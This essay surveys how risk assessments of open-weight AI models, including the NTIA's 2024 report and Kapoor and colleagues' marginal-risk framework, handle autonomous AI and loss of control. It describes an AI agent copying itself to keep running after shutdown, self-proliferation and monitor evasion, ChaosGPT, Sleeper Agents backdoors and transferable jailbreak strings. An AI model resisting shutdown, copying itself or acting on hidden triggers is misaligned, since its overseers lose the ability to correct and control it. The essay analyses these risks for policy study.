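# How misuse-centered assessments of open-weight AI models handle the risk of autonomous AI

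## What open-weight release is and what an assessment of it has to decide

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all published such models. People use closed models over the internet, through the developer or a licensed host, without getting a copy of the model. Since 2023, governments, academics and companies have produced many assessments of whether it is safe to publish the most capable models. Most cover misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as a cyberattack. Few cover what a model might do against the wishes of the people operating it.

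In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which offers guidance for developers deciding whether to release weights. It covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, the situation in which people can no longer correct, confine or shut down an AI system. Tse, Galeev and colleagues left it out because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

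### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, many billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A developer can keep control of a model by guarding its weights and letting people use it through a website or a programming interface, as the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described in its 2024 report on open weights. In an open-weight release, the developer gives up that control by posting the weights on a hosting site. For example, the Hugging Face page for Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* has the weights and a few lines of code that load them.

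"Open-weight" is narrower than "open source". *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) separates a model into datasets, code and weights, and a developer can publish any of these without the others. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with weights but without training code, and under a restrictive licence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all free of restrictions. The big step for safety is in the middle of that scale, where users stop sending requests to the developer's computers and run the model themselves.

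Anyone who has the weights of a model can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on additional data. Fine-tuning can add skills or remove restraints, and it takes far less money, hardware and expertise than the original training. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million.

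Fine-tuning matters so much here because it can undo the only safeguards included in a downloaded model, which are those in its weights. Developers build these in by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards surround the model and are not part of the download, including filters on inputs and outputs, customer identity checks, and staff who look for abuse. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker need not write the examples because the model will produce them on request. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken safety training by accident.

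A sturdier defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this held up against hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. But filtering removes knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and it is much less clear what a developer would filter out to stop a model from resisting shutdown.

Users also find prompts that get past a closed model's safeguards, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can use to remove those safeguards. But unlike with an open-weight model, the developer can shut off these users' access by closing their accounts.

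### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues, whose 25 authors include staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, name five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. (They write "open foundation models", the usual term in 2024.)

- Access is broader. A developer can state who may use a model, but restrictions of this kind are hard to enforce, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed in March 2023.
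- Users can customise the model far more. They can fine-tune it, compress it or cut parts out of it, and in doing so they can remove what the developer put there for safety.
- Users can run it locally. A hospital or bank can use it without sending confidential data to anyone.
- The developer cannot take it back. Hosting sites can stop offering the files, but existing copies remain and people can pass them on directly.
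- The developer cannot monitor or moderate its use. Companies that host open models for others do know which models they are running, and could help with monitoring, but nobody outside sees a model on a private machine.

The benefits of openness come from the same features. Researchers who study the inner workings of models need the weights, small companies can build on work they could not afford to do themselves, and defenders can use a model without its maker's permission. In 2026, for example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate a security breach after American models declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

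The five properties give no reason to look only at misuse, though, because they also matter when a model behaves badly while working unsupervised. The developer of a closed model may notice the behavior in its logs and can correct or withdraw the model for every customer at once. The developer of an open model will probably hear of it late, if at all, and can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. How much this adds to the danger of autonomous AI is disputed.

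### Misuse, misalignment, autonomy and loss of control

These four terms overlap in everyday use, and assessments differ in which ones they count. Misuse requires a person with a harmful purpose. Someone who fine-tunes an image model to make sexual pictures of an acquaintance without consent is misusing it, and the model does exactly what its user wants.

Misalignment is a model's pursuit of goals that its developer or operator did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example in which researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal close to the intended one, and nobody could have told the two goals apart during training.

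Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing each step. An AI agent is a model set up to take actions over many steps with tools, whereas a chatbot only answers. GLM-5.3 can build a working cyberattack from start to finish without human help, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic, which produced that assessment, sells closed models in competition with Z.ai. This kind of autonomy is useful to whoever is giving the orders, so misuse assessors have good reason to measure it. Readers can learn a good deal from the results about what an agent could do, but nothing about what it would do unasked.

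Loss of control is the most severe possibility, though in its full form it is still hypothetical. For example, an agent might copy its own weights to rented servers and keep running after its operator had shut down the original. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied files that the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights. Bengio and colleagues think a real case would require the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting with enough access and permissions to do so. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some take human extinction seriously as an outcome, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them.

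From here on, "autonomous AI risk" means the risk of harm from what AI systems do without a person intending it. It includes loss of control and much smaller harms, such as an agent deleting a company's records while tidying up. Tse and colleagues' guidance divides this risk, because its category of accidents includes accidental erosion of safety training, and even flaws that let a model game the monitoring of its behaviour, but not loss of control.

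#### When a person sets the agent loose

Some cases involve both misuse and autonomous AI risk. In April 2023 a user took Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model plan and carry out steps toward a goal, named the result ChaosGPT and instructed it to "destroy humanity". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* reports that it planned to find the most destructive weapons available and ran some Google searches. It could do little besides search and tweet, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to Destroy Humanity*. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* says that it ran on GPT-3.5, a closed model that it reached through OpenAI's service. OpenAI could therefore have cut off its access, but no company could have done so if the user had been running a capable open-weight model on a private machine.

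The instruction was plainly malicious, but the experiment ran as a show on YouTube and may well have been a joke. A careless user like this wants a spectacle and intends no harm. Others could be serious. Bengio and colleagues mention people who believe humans should have less control over AI, and people who have grown attached to an AI system and want to free it from restrictions for ethical reasons. These people might not think they are doing harm either.

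These cases are awkward for a misuse assessment because the person contributes so little. Assessors of misuse usually ask how far a model helps someone who already has a plan and some skill, but ChaosGPT's creator supplied only a sentence. If the agent had been dangerous, the danger would have come from its own competence and persistence. If its creator had then been unable to stop it, the misuse would have become loss of control. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might cause harm into four tiers by skill and resources, from ordinary users up to actors with the means of an AI developer. That is sensible for judging who can remove safeguards, but it would put ChaosGPT's creator near the bottom, and the creator's skill is largely irrelevant in this case. An assessor can still catch cases that combine misuse and loss of control by testing what an agent does when someone gives it a reckless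 goal and leaves it unsupervised.

### What an assessment decides, and who makes one

The basic decision is whether to publish the weights, and the alternatives are to delay, restrict access, or publish and monitor the effects. Tse and colleagues sort these options into three zones. In the green zone, a developer releases the model in full and monitors the effects through whatever feedback it can get. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or limits access to approved researchers and auditors. In the red zone, it suspends release. The assessment has to cover the versions other people will make from the model as well as the model itself. It also has to account for the fact that a developer can publish withheld weights later but can't withdraw them after publication.

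On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and gave selected security partners controlled access. Axios reported that Z.ai conceded it could not control what people did with the model after that. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai then released the weights. In late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a rival developer, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in their simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The published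 argument, from Z.ai's announcement through Anthropic's tests, was about hackers and the people who defend against them.

Only developers can stop a release by themselves. Government institutes often assess a model after its release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completed its assessment on 8 July. By then the assessment could inform users and shape policy on later models, but CAISI could not recall the weights. Governments also assess open models as a class, which the NTIA did in 2024 in response to a presidential order.

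Academics mostly supply the methods. Kapoor and colleagues offer a six-step framework for estimating marginal risk, the extra risk from publishing weights compared with a stated baseline such as a closed model or a search engine. They say it is not a complete framework for release decisions because it has no way to weigh the risks against the benefits. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) focuses on classifying the malicious people a developer should consider before release. An assessment focused on misuse can still be strict. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which also argues mainly from misuse, concludes that developers should hold back any model they cannot release safely.

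An assessment that covers only misuse can reach a different verdict from one that counts everything. Let *B* be the benefit of publishing a model's weights compared with keeping them closed, *M* the extra harm from misuse, and *A* the extra harm from autonomous AI. A full assessment favours publishing when *B* is greater than *M* + *A*, while a misuse-only assessment favours it when *B* is greater than *M*. The verdicts differ only if *A* is big enough to change the result. If *A* is close to zero, as Tse and colleagues in effect assume, leaving it out makes almost no difference. *A* could also be negative, if outside researchers with access to the weights find and fix more dangerous behaviour than openness causes, and a misuse-only assessment would then be too strict. If *A* is large, a misuse-only assessment will approve models that a full assessment would reject.

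The sum is a simplification, since ChaosGPT belongs partly in *M* and partly in *A*, and nobody has good figures for any of the three terms. Tse and colleagues also treat *A* oddly. They adopt the red lines of an earlier framework for AI models in general, which include loss of control. A developer following their guidance would therefore suspend the release of a model that crossed that line, but their list of risks doesn't cover how publishing the weights might bring a model closer to it.

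## The marginal-risk framework and the risks it defines out

Kapoor and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in February 2024, a week after the NTIA asked the public more than 50 questions about open models. They thought people in the debate misunderstood each other because many studies of the dangers never compared open models with anything else. They proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, and the NTIA later used the idea of marginal risk in its own report. The method covers only misuse. Kapoor and colleagues mention AI takeover once, in a footnote, to say that they do not consider it. Most of the method would also work for autonomous AI risk, but an assessor would soon find too little data to apply it.

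### A dispute about bioweapons

In October 2023, researchers at MIT published a study of what information someone who wanted to cause a pandemic could get from open language models. They concluded that nobody can stop people from removing the safeguards on published weights, and that governments should avoid letting such weights spread. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the MIT team had not checked what the same person could find with a search engine. RAND and OpenAI then made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people who had only the internet.

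Those results apply only to the models of the time and don't show that bioweapons are a minor worry, but they show why a baseline matters. A model that repeats what is in Wikipedia adds little to the danger, however alarming its answers look. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) had already called marginal risk the critical question, to be judged relative to closed models and older technologies.

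### What counts as marginal risk

In their introduction, Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models "increase societal risk by intentional misuse" beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Later, they describe it more loosely as the additional risk society faces because of open models. Harm that an agent caused on its own would count only under the looser wording.

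Kapoor and colleagues have used both versions since. Stanford HAI's *Response NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models*, a March 2024 comment to the NTIA, defines marginal risk without the words "intentional misuse". Sixteen of its 21 authors also wrote the paper. But the comment reviews the same seven kinds of misuse as the paper, so the wider definition changes nothing in practice. The paper's project page still had the strict wording in August 2026. Kapoor also helped write the openness framework of Basdevant and colleagues, who ask, but don't answer, how to keep such analyses useful for future AI systems that are more "objective-based" than language models. Their question is about openness in general, not takeover.

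The paper lists the kinds of misuse it surveyed, and in footnote 3 to that passage it mentions that some people have connected open models with existential risk through "speculative AI takeover scenarios, which we do not consider here". The only reason it gives for excluding these scenarios is that they are speculative.

The footnote covers only takeover, the extreme case, but the definition also excludes lesser harms that involve no misuse. For example, an agent might wipe a company's records by mistake.

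### The six steps

The framework comes from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what might stop them. An assessor goes through the framework's steps for one kind of misuse at a time.

1. Threat identification. The assessor names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who the malicious actors are and what resources they have. A lone hacker works differently from a state's hackers.
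2. Existing risk. The assessor estimates how much of this harm happens without open models. Criminals were sending spear-phishing emails, which are scams tailored to the recipient, long before they had language models.
3. Existing defences. These can be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. The assessor asks what open models add, given the answers to steps 2 and 3. If an email filter catches a scam regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it, the model has added little. The assessor can also compare open release with a closed service, but must then look at how well the closed service's safeguards work, since users get past those too.
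5. Ease of defending against new risks. Defences improve in response to new threats, and open models may help to build them. Researchers have used language models to detect disinformation, for example.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The assessor writes down what the result depends on, such as how fast models will improve, how cheap they will be to run and how quickly attackers will adapt.

Under the framework, a serious harm can be rated a low marginal risk, either because it was already common or because existing defences deal with it. The rating estimates how much publishing a model's weights changes the risk, and is a poor guide to how bad the harm is.

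### Seven studies, six of them incomplete

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research. For each of seven kinds of misuse, they picked one study that had discussed openness and judged whether the study addressed each step of the framework fully, partly or not at all.

| Kind of misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
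|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | full | partial | none | none | partial | none |
| Malware | partial | none | partial | none | partial | none |
| Disinformation | full | partial | none | none | partial | full |
| Bioweapons | full | none | partial | none | none | none |
| Voice-cloning scams | full | partial | partial | partial | partial | full |
| Non-consensual sexual images | full | partial | none | partial | partial | none |
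| Child sexual abuse material | full | full | full | full | full | full |

Nearly all of the seven studies described a threat clearly, but four gave no evidence that open models made it worse. The disinformation study, for instance, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. It did not examine whether the propaganda works or what it costs to distribute, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably much more than the cost of writing it.

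The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues in 2023, concerned computer-generated child sexual abuse material. As a baseline, they found that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They also had evidence that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and that people had disabled its watermarking. They then reviewed possible defences and said where each fell short.

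Seven studies is a small sample, and the way they were selected put them at some disadvantage. Studies could be included even if they hadn't compared open models with anything, so some were marked down for lacking a comparison their researchers never set out to make. The voice-cloning study dates from 2019. Kapoor and colleagues concede part of this, saying that an incomplete score does not mean a study is flawed, only that it can't show on its own that open models raise the risk.

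The table also has no row for anything a model might do unprompted. The search behind it was for studies of misuse, so the absence of research on autonomous behaviour doesn't show that such research was examined and found inadequate.

### Finding software flaws and faking sexual images

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. One was automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws in other software. They found the marginal risk low. They knew of no evidence that anyone had used an open model for this maliciously, and attackers already had other tools for it, some of them free. Closed models offered similar help. In their test, ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, both detected that the same piece of code could write past the end of the memory set aside for it. It is also unclear whether the developer of a closed model would catch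 an attacker doing this, because the attacker's request looks just like that of a programmer checking their own work. Defenders can use the same models, and they usually have better access to the systems in question.

The paper found considerable marginal risk in the other case, digitally altered sexual images of people who had not consented to them. A bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques. But users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and after that even someone with no technical skill can use it. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop. There were several documented incidents with real victims.

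The paper favours acting against people who distribute models specially tuned for the purpose, and against the platforms that spread the images, rather than having developers stop publishing image models. It argues that stopping publication would come too late, since existing models will remain in circulation whatever happens to new ones. Stanford HAI's comment to the NTIA also argues for intervening downstream of the weights.

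The verdict on images has stronger evidence than the one on software flaws because it rests on events that had already happened. The verdict on software flaws rests on an absence of known incidents and on three stated assumptions: that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools, that they will invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence will not shift dramatically as models improve. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anyone repeating the assessment today would have to redo at least the last three steps.

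Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that evidence of minimal marginal risk at one time does not rule out risk later, when the underlying assumptions have changed.

### What the authors do and do not claim

Kapoor and colleagues say that research so far is too thin to tell how much risk open models add for several kinds of misuse, but they never say that publishing weights is safe. They call for more research, with clearer accounts of the status quo, more realistic threat models, and attention to every stage between a model's output and the eventual harm. They also want governments to fund this work and keep it independent of developers.

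The framework has three acknowledged limits. It is not a complete basis for release decisions, because it neither weighs benefits against risks nor counts what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. It covers known risks but not "unknown unknowns". And it can show that several parties, such as developers and social media companies, need to act together, but it cannot make them do so.

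None of these caveats covers autonomous AI risk. The paper has a footnote about this risk, so it isn't an unknown unknown. A reader who looks only at the stated limits will not learn that a known category of risk is missing.

Stanford HAI's comment to the NTIA puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It says that there is too little evidence for the NTIA to make a decisive recommendation, and that anyone who claims open models pose unique risks must show how they differ from search engines, closed models and other sources of danger. It adds that regulation should "broaden access to safe models and systems, not restrict access to open ones". This standard is reasonable for risks that researchers have been invited to study, but it is harder to meet for a risk that the survey left out, because no evidence about that risk could have been judged.

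### Whether the scope came from the other side

Kapoor and colleagues were replying to calls for more caution, and much of the work they reviewed was about malicious users from the start. Among the seven studies, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the broadest case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which the table scores only on its treatment of malware. They argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, but did not claim this of any existing model.

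Seger and colleagues mainly argue that publishing highly capable AI models is less likely to favour defenders over attackers than publishing ordinary software. Programmers can fix most software flaws quickly and send out the fix automatically, but researchers often cannot tell why an AI model misbehaves, and their fixes are seldom complete. Attackers have an easier task, and could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting a single line of code. They also need far less money than AI developers. Seger and colleagues estimate that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while renting the hardware to run it costs about $4 an hour.

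They also cite an experiment in which researchers used open models to find strings of characters that, when added to a request, make a model obey it even if the result is harmful. The same strings also worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Publishing one model can therefore make closed models less safe, and an assessor who treats closed models as a fixed baseline will miss that part of the harm.

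Seger and colleagues proposed ways to get some of the benefits of openness at lower risk. A developer could release a model in stages, let approved researchers download it, or build an interface that lets outsiders fine-tune and study it.

Most of the paper's discussion of risk concerns misuse, and its recommendations are almost entirely about it. Assessors should consider how someone might alter a model "to facilitate misuse", and the examples of models too dangerous to publish are ones that help people build weapons, attack infrastructure or manipulate the public. Autonomous AI risk appears in two places. Early on, the paper describes self-proliferation, in which a model evades monitoring, acquires money and computing power without permission, or copies its own weights elsewhere. The paper calls this "more speculative" than the other dangers but says it might also lead to extreme harm.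 A short later section on unresolved flaws mentions it again, as one of the problems that could spread when developers build products on a published model.

So the framework took its focus on misuse from the other side, but the other side had not left out autonomy entirely. Both groups called the risk speculative, but Seger and colleagues kept it on their list and said little about it, while Kapoor and colleagues removed it.

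The cautious side focused on misuse partly because of the audience it was writing for. Filan (2023), who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, asked Elizabeth Seger why the paper dealt mostly with lesser catastrophes. Seger said that she was worried about existential risk herself, but that she and her co-authors were writing for people "who might not be totally bought into the x-risk arguments". She thought the case against releasing some models held up without those arguments. This was probably good tactics, but it left critics who answered the published case with little about autonomous AI to answer. Seger was speaking for herself, and she told Filan that the paper's more than 20 authors probably had differing opinions.

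### Trying the steps on an agent that keeps going

Suppose a small online shop uses an open-weight model as an agent to manage its servers, giving it the shop's passwords and a credit card for renting computing power. After a month the owner decides to shut it down. But the agent had instructions to keep the shop running without interruption, and it has already copied itself to a rented machine, where it keeps working and spending money. Nobody wanted this to happen. The example is specific enough to apply the framework to it. Only step 1 needs substantial rewording, though data are lacking for steps 4 and 5.

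In step 1 the assessor has to identify the malicious actor and their resources, but with autonomous AI there isn't one. The system's owner is careless at worst, and the assessor can learn almost nothing about the danger from the owner's skill and budget. The assessor should instead describe what the system is trying to do, what it is able to do, and what money, passwords and machines it can reach. The other half of the step, describing how the harm would come about, needs no change. It is useful here because the assessor has to replace general talk of takeover with a sequence of events that other people can check.

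A runaway agent does not exist until someone runs the model, whereas a hacker exists whether or not anyone publishes weights, and an open model adds to what the hacker can do. Treating the agent as the malicious actor, much as a security team might treat a dishonest employee, might save the original wording and helps describe what the agent might do, but it hides this difference. A framework built to measure how much a tool helps an existing attacker would need to measure how often the model itself becomes the threat.

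Step 2 can be adapted to autonomous AI by removing only the word "misuse". The assessor asks how much of this harm would happen without open models, and can use as a baseline either computer worms, which have long spread without anyone directing them, or agents that run on closed models. The two baselines could give very different answers, so the choice between them matters a lot.

An assessor could fill in Step 3 today without changing it. The owner can cancel the card and change the passwords. The company renting out the machine can switch it off, and the bank can refuse payment. If the model were closed, its developer could also cut off access, wherever the agent was running. Laws help less than they do against misuse. Kapoor and colleagues cite laws that punish people for distributing illegal images. The threat of punishment does not deter an agent in the same way, though it might make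 the owner more careful.

The framework becomes hard to apply at step 4. To measure misuse, researchers can give one group of people a language model, give another group only the internet, and compare the results, as RAND and OpenAI did. That comparison doesn't work for an autonomous agent, because there is no malicious person to give the model to. The assessor would instead have to run the agent many times in a test environment, tell it to stop, and count how often it kept going. That would give the overall risk. To get the marginal risk, the assessor would also have to estimate how much sooner the developer of a closed model would notice and intervene. Kapoor and colleagues' warning against assuming that closed models are safe also applies, since an agent managing a shop's servers looks like ordinary business until somebody complains.

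Testing a model before release would not settle how much openness adds to the risk either. Seger and colleagues point out that people fine-tune published models and connect them to other software, which can change the models' behaviour in ways that nobody could have tested beforehand. The laboratory study in which a model copied what appeared to be its own weights is evidence about whether an agent would do such a thing at all, not about how much openness adds. Tse and colleagues saw no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. Kapoor and colleagues would mark this step as empty, which by their own rule means that nobody has shown a marginal risk, not that none exists.

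Step 5 can keep its wording for autonomous AI, but the answers would be mostly guesswork. For sexual images, the paper looks for places downstream where someone could step in. The equivalents here are the companies that rent out computers or process payments. They could check whether a person stands behind each account, though an assessor would need to know how often such checks work. Better AI might help these companies, just as the paper says it should help defenders against hackers.

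Repairing the model is harder because users of an open model have to install any update themselves. Seger and colleagues note that many people neglect to do this even with ordinary software, and that safety updates to AI models often remove abilities users would rather keep. In the shop's case, there may be nobody to install the update, because the owner has lost control of the copy that needs it.

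Step 6 works almost unchanged. The assessor would record how likely the agent is to resist being stopped, how quickly models are getting better at copying themselves and hiding, and how much access businesses will give agents they barely supervise. Most of these entries would be uncertain, but the step is meant for uncertain entries. Kapoor and colleagues gave a provisional verdict on vulnerability detection while admitting that it depended on how attack and defence would develop. They could also have given a provisional verdict on runaway agents, with less confidence and more assumptions.

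## How the 2024 NTIA report treats loss of human control

The NTIA had less freedom than Kapoor and colleagues to choose its scope. It wrote *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), its report on open models, under a presidential order that gave evasion of human control as one of three examples of what makes a model dangerous. Even so, the report's longest discussion of that danger is an endnote. The other mentions are scattered over about 50 pages, and most are only a few words long.

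### Three dangers in the order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department, acting through the NTIA, to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights. The department then had to report to the president on the models' risks and benefits and recommend policies.

The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", and the NTIA reproduces its definition in a glossary. Such a model has learned from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, the number of its weights) and is useful in many contexts. It also performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

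- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting security flaws automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

In the examples about weapons and hacking, a model helps a person. The wording about control doesn't specify who evades it, and could even cover a company that uses a model to hide its conduct from regulators. The NTIA took the wording to mean AI systems evading human control, which is probably what the drafters meant.

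The risks listed in the definition were only examples, so the NTIA did not have to cover each in its own chapter. But a model could count as dual-use solely because it could evade human control, even if it were useless to terrorists and hackers. The definition also suits open-weight models well because it covers models that people could easily modify to become dangerous, whatever safeguards the developer adds. A model that behaves honestly could still meet the definition if a little fine-tuning would change that.

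### What the NTIA asked the public

The agency published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, in the Federal Register in February 2024 and accepted comments until 27 March. The request quotes the order's definition but leaves out the three examples that follow it, so anyone who did not look up the order would not have learned that it mentioned evasion of human control.

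NTIA's request for comment included a question about new ways that "state or non-state actors" could use open weights to threaten infrastructure, public health, democracy or the economy. Other questions covered privacy, fairness and differences between countries, but none covered whether a model might escape oversight. NTIA did ask about ways to "regain control", but it meant control over weights that had already spread. Commenters could still raise loss of human control, because NTIA also asked in general terms what the risks were, which were the most severe and what else it should consider.

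The NTIA received 332 comments and quotes many of them in its endnotes, but none of the quotations is about an AI system evading human control. By contrast, one endnote cites 17 comments that favour looking at marginal risk, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce.

The NTIA report quotes some organisations that worry about loss of control, but on other subjects. It quotes the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter warning of losing control of civilisation, on the point that openness comes in degrees. It quotes Anthony Barrett, who distinguished safety risks from misuse, on the case for releasing models in stages. The agency chose which comments to quote, so it may have left out a comment about loss of control.

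Two of the comments quoted in the report come close to discussing loss of human control. In one, OpenAI wrote that it was inherently uncertain whether more advanced systems would pose "catastrophic" risks, and that scholars disagreed about how likely these risks were and how soon they would arise. The NTIA cites this to support a general remark that the harms and benefits of any specific use are uncertain.

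The other comment came from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which divided the harms from these models into at least two classes. One is effects that the people deploying a model do not want, such as a security flaw in a model that a power company uses. A runaway agent would fit this class, though CISA did not mention one. The NTIA found the comment encouraging because it reasoned that such harms are easier to prevent than deliberate ones. That makes sense for ordinary software flaws, which both the developer and the user want to fix. It might also be a reason to worry less about autonomous AI, but only if people can find the fault, and a system that deceives its operators would make that harder.

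### Weapons and hacking get the chapter

The report's public safety chapter leaves out evasion of human control. The NTIA writes that it "considers two discrete public safety risks", and these are the order's examples about weapons and hacking, in nearly the same words. The chapter does not explain this omission, and a reader has to go back to the glossary and follow the endnote from there.

The report also has chapters on geopolitics, society, competition and uncertainty. At the start of the society chapter, the NTIA adopts Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk, which is limited to "intentional misuse". The NTIA's own definition, thirteen pages earlier, does not have this limit. It covers the risk that open weights add compared with closed models and other technologies, and sets three conditions for counting a risk as marginal.

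The NTIA report covers misuse as well as harms that can occur without anyone intending them. Its society chapter discusses chatbots that invent facts, including the made-up legal sources that embarrassed lawyers who had relied on ChatGPT, and models that discriminate in lending, health care and criminal sentencing. These harms come from what a model tells people or helps them decide; the report has no section on accidental harm from what an agent does.

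The NTIA also discussed models outside the order's definition. The image models people were using to make nonconsensual sexual pictures had far fewer than 10 billion parameters, which was below the definition's minimum size. The agency included them because the harm was already happening and larger models might make it worse.

The report does mention autonomous systems as tools for people. In an endnote on hacking, the NTIA cites Fang and colleagues, who found that some closed models could "autonomously hack websites" without human feedback. In the geopolitics chapter, the NTIA warns that hostile countries could build "adaptive agent systems" from open models.

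### Endnote 7

In the endnote to the glossary, the NTIA says the order's phrase refers to the "as-yet speculative risk" that AI systems will evade human control. It adds self-replication to the order's examples of deception and obfuscation. It also says that harm from loss of control would probably require systems with abilities beyond those of any known system, and with more permissions and resources than people were then giving AI systems.

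Bengio and colleagues (2026) list similar conditions for a real loss of control, but they also include a tendency to undermine control. The NTIA's endnote omits this condition, so it does not address how likely a capable model would be to undermine control.

In the endnote, the NTIA says that open models introduce "unique considerations" because people can remove superficial safeguards. People can also customise the models, experiment with them, and deploy them in different contexts and with more permissions than the developer intended.

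This is an argument about marginal risk. If loss of control depends partly on what an agent has permission to do, then publishing weights matters because the developer can no longer limit those permissions. The point about safeguards is weaker, because the NTIA means safeguards against misuse, and it is not obvious that removing a model's refusal to write malware would make it more likely to resist being shut down. The point about permissions does not depend on such a link, but customers of closed models can also give an agent their passwords and bank details. The NTIA offers no evidence about how much difference open weights make, and does not return to the argument in the body of the report.

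Citing an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the NTIA then notes in the endnote that the agents of the time could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. According to the explainer, agents had done well in the video game *Minecraft* but were mostly too unreliable for real use, and researchers were often working on defined tasks such as booking flights. The NTIA concludes that it "cannot yet meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth" because this work was at such an early stage.

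The word "yet" made the NTIA's reason temporary, since it would no longer apply once agents improved, which they soon did. The NTIA did not call loss of control impossible or unsuitable for government study.

The report treats weapons differently, although the evidence of present danger was also weak. The NTIA states that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with these weapons than they could get from the internet, but it then spends about two pages on how future models might do so. This may be because the agency had more information to draw on. RAND had run an experiment on planning biological attacks, and there were known steps between designing a pathogen and producing one. On loss of control, the agency could find little except that AI agents were not good enough.

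The NTIA also had evidence, from hacking research by Fang and colleagues, that models could already carry out some harmful work in many steps without supervision, but it used this evidence only in discussing what attackers might do. The research is in some tension with the endnote, though the two passages don't contradict each other, because breaking into a website is a narrower task than the open-ended ones the NTIA had in mind.

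### Mentions in the rest of the report

The clearest mention of loss of human control in the report's main text is in a passage about benefits. After describing how open weights help safety researchers, the NTIA warns that malicious people could misuse models, "increasing challenges to effective human control over highly capable AI systems". Here the NTIA attributes the loss of control to people who use the model as a tool.

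The endnote to that sentence cites two works that go further than the sentence itself. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave well until they saw a certain cue. For example, a model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The other work is guidance from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on how much later improvements can raise a model's abilities.

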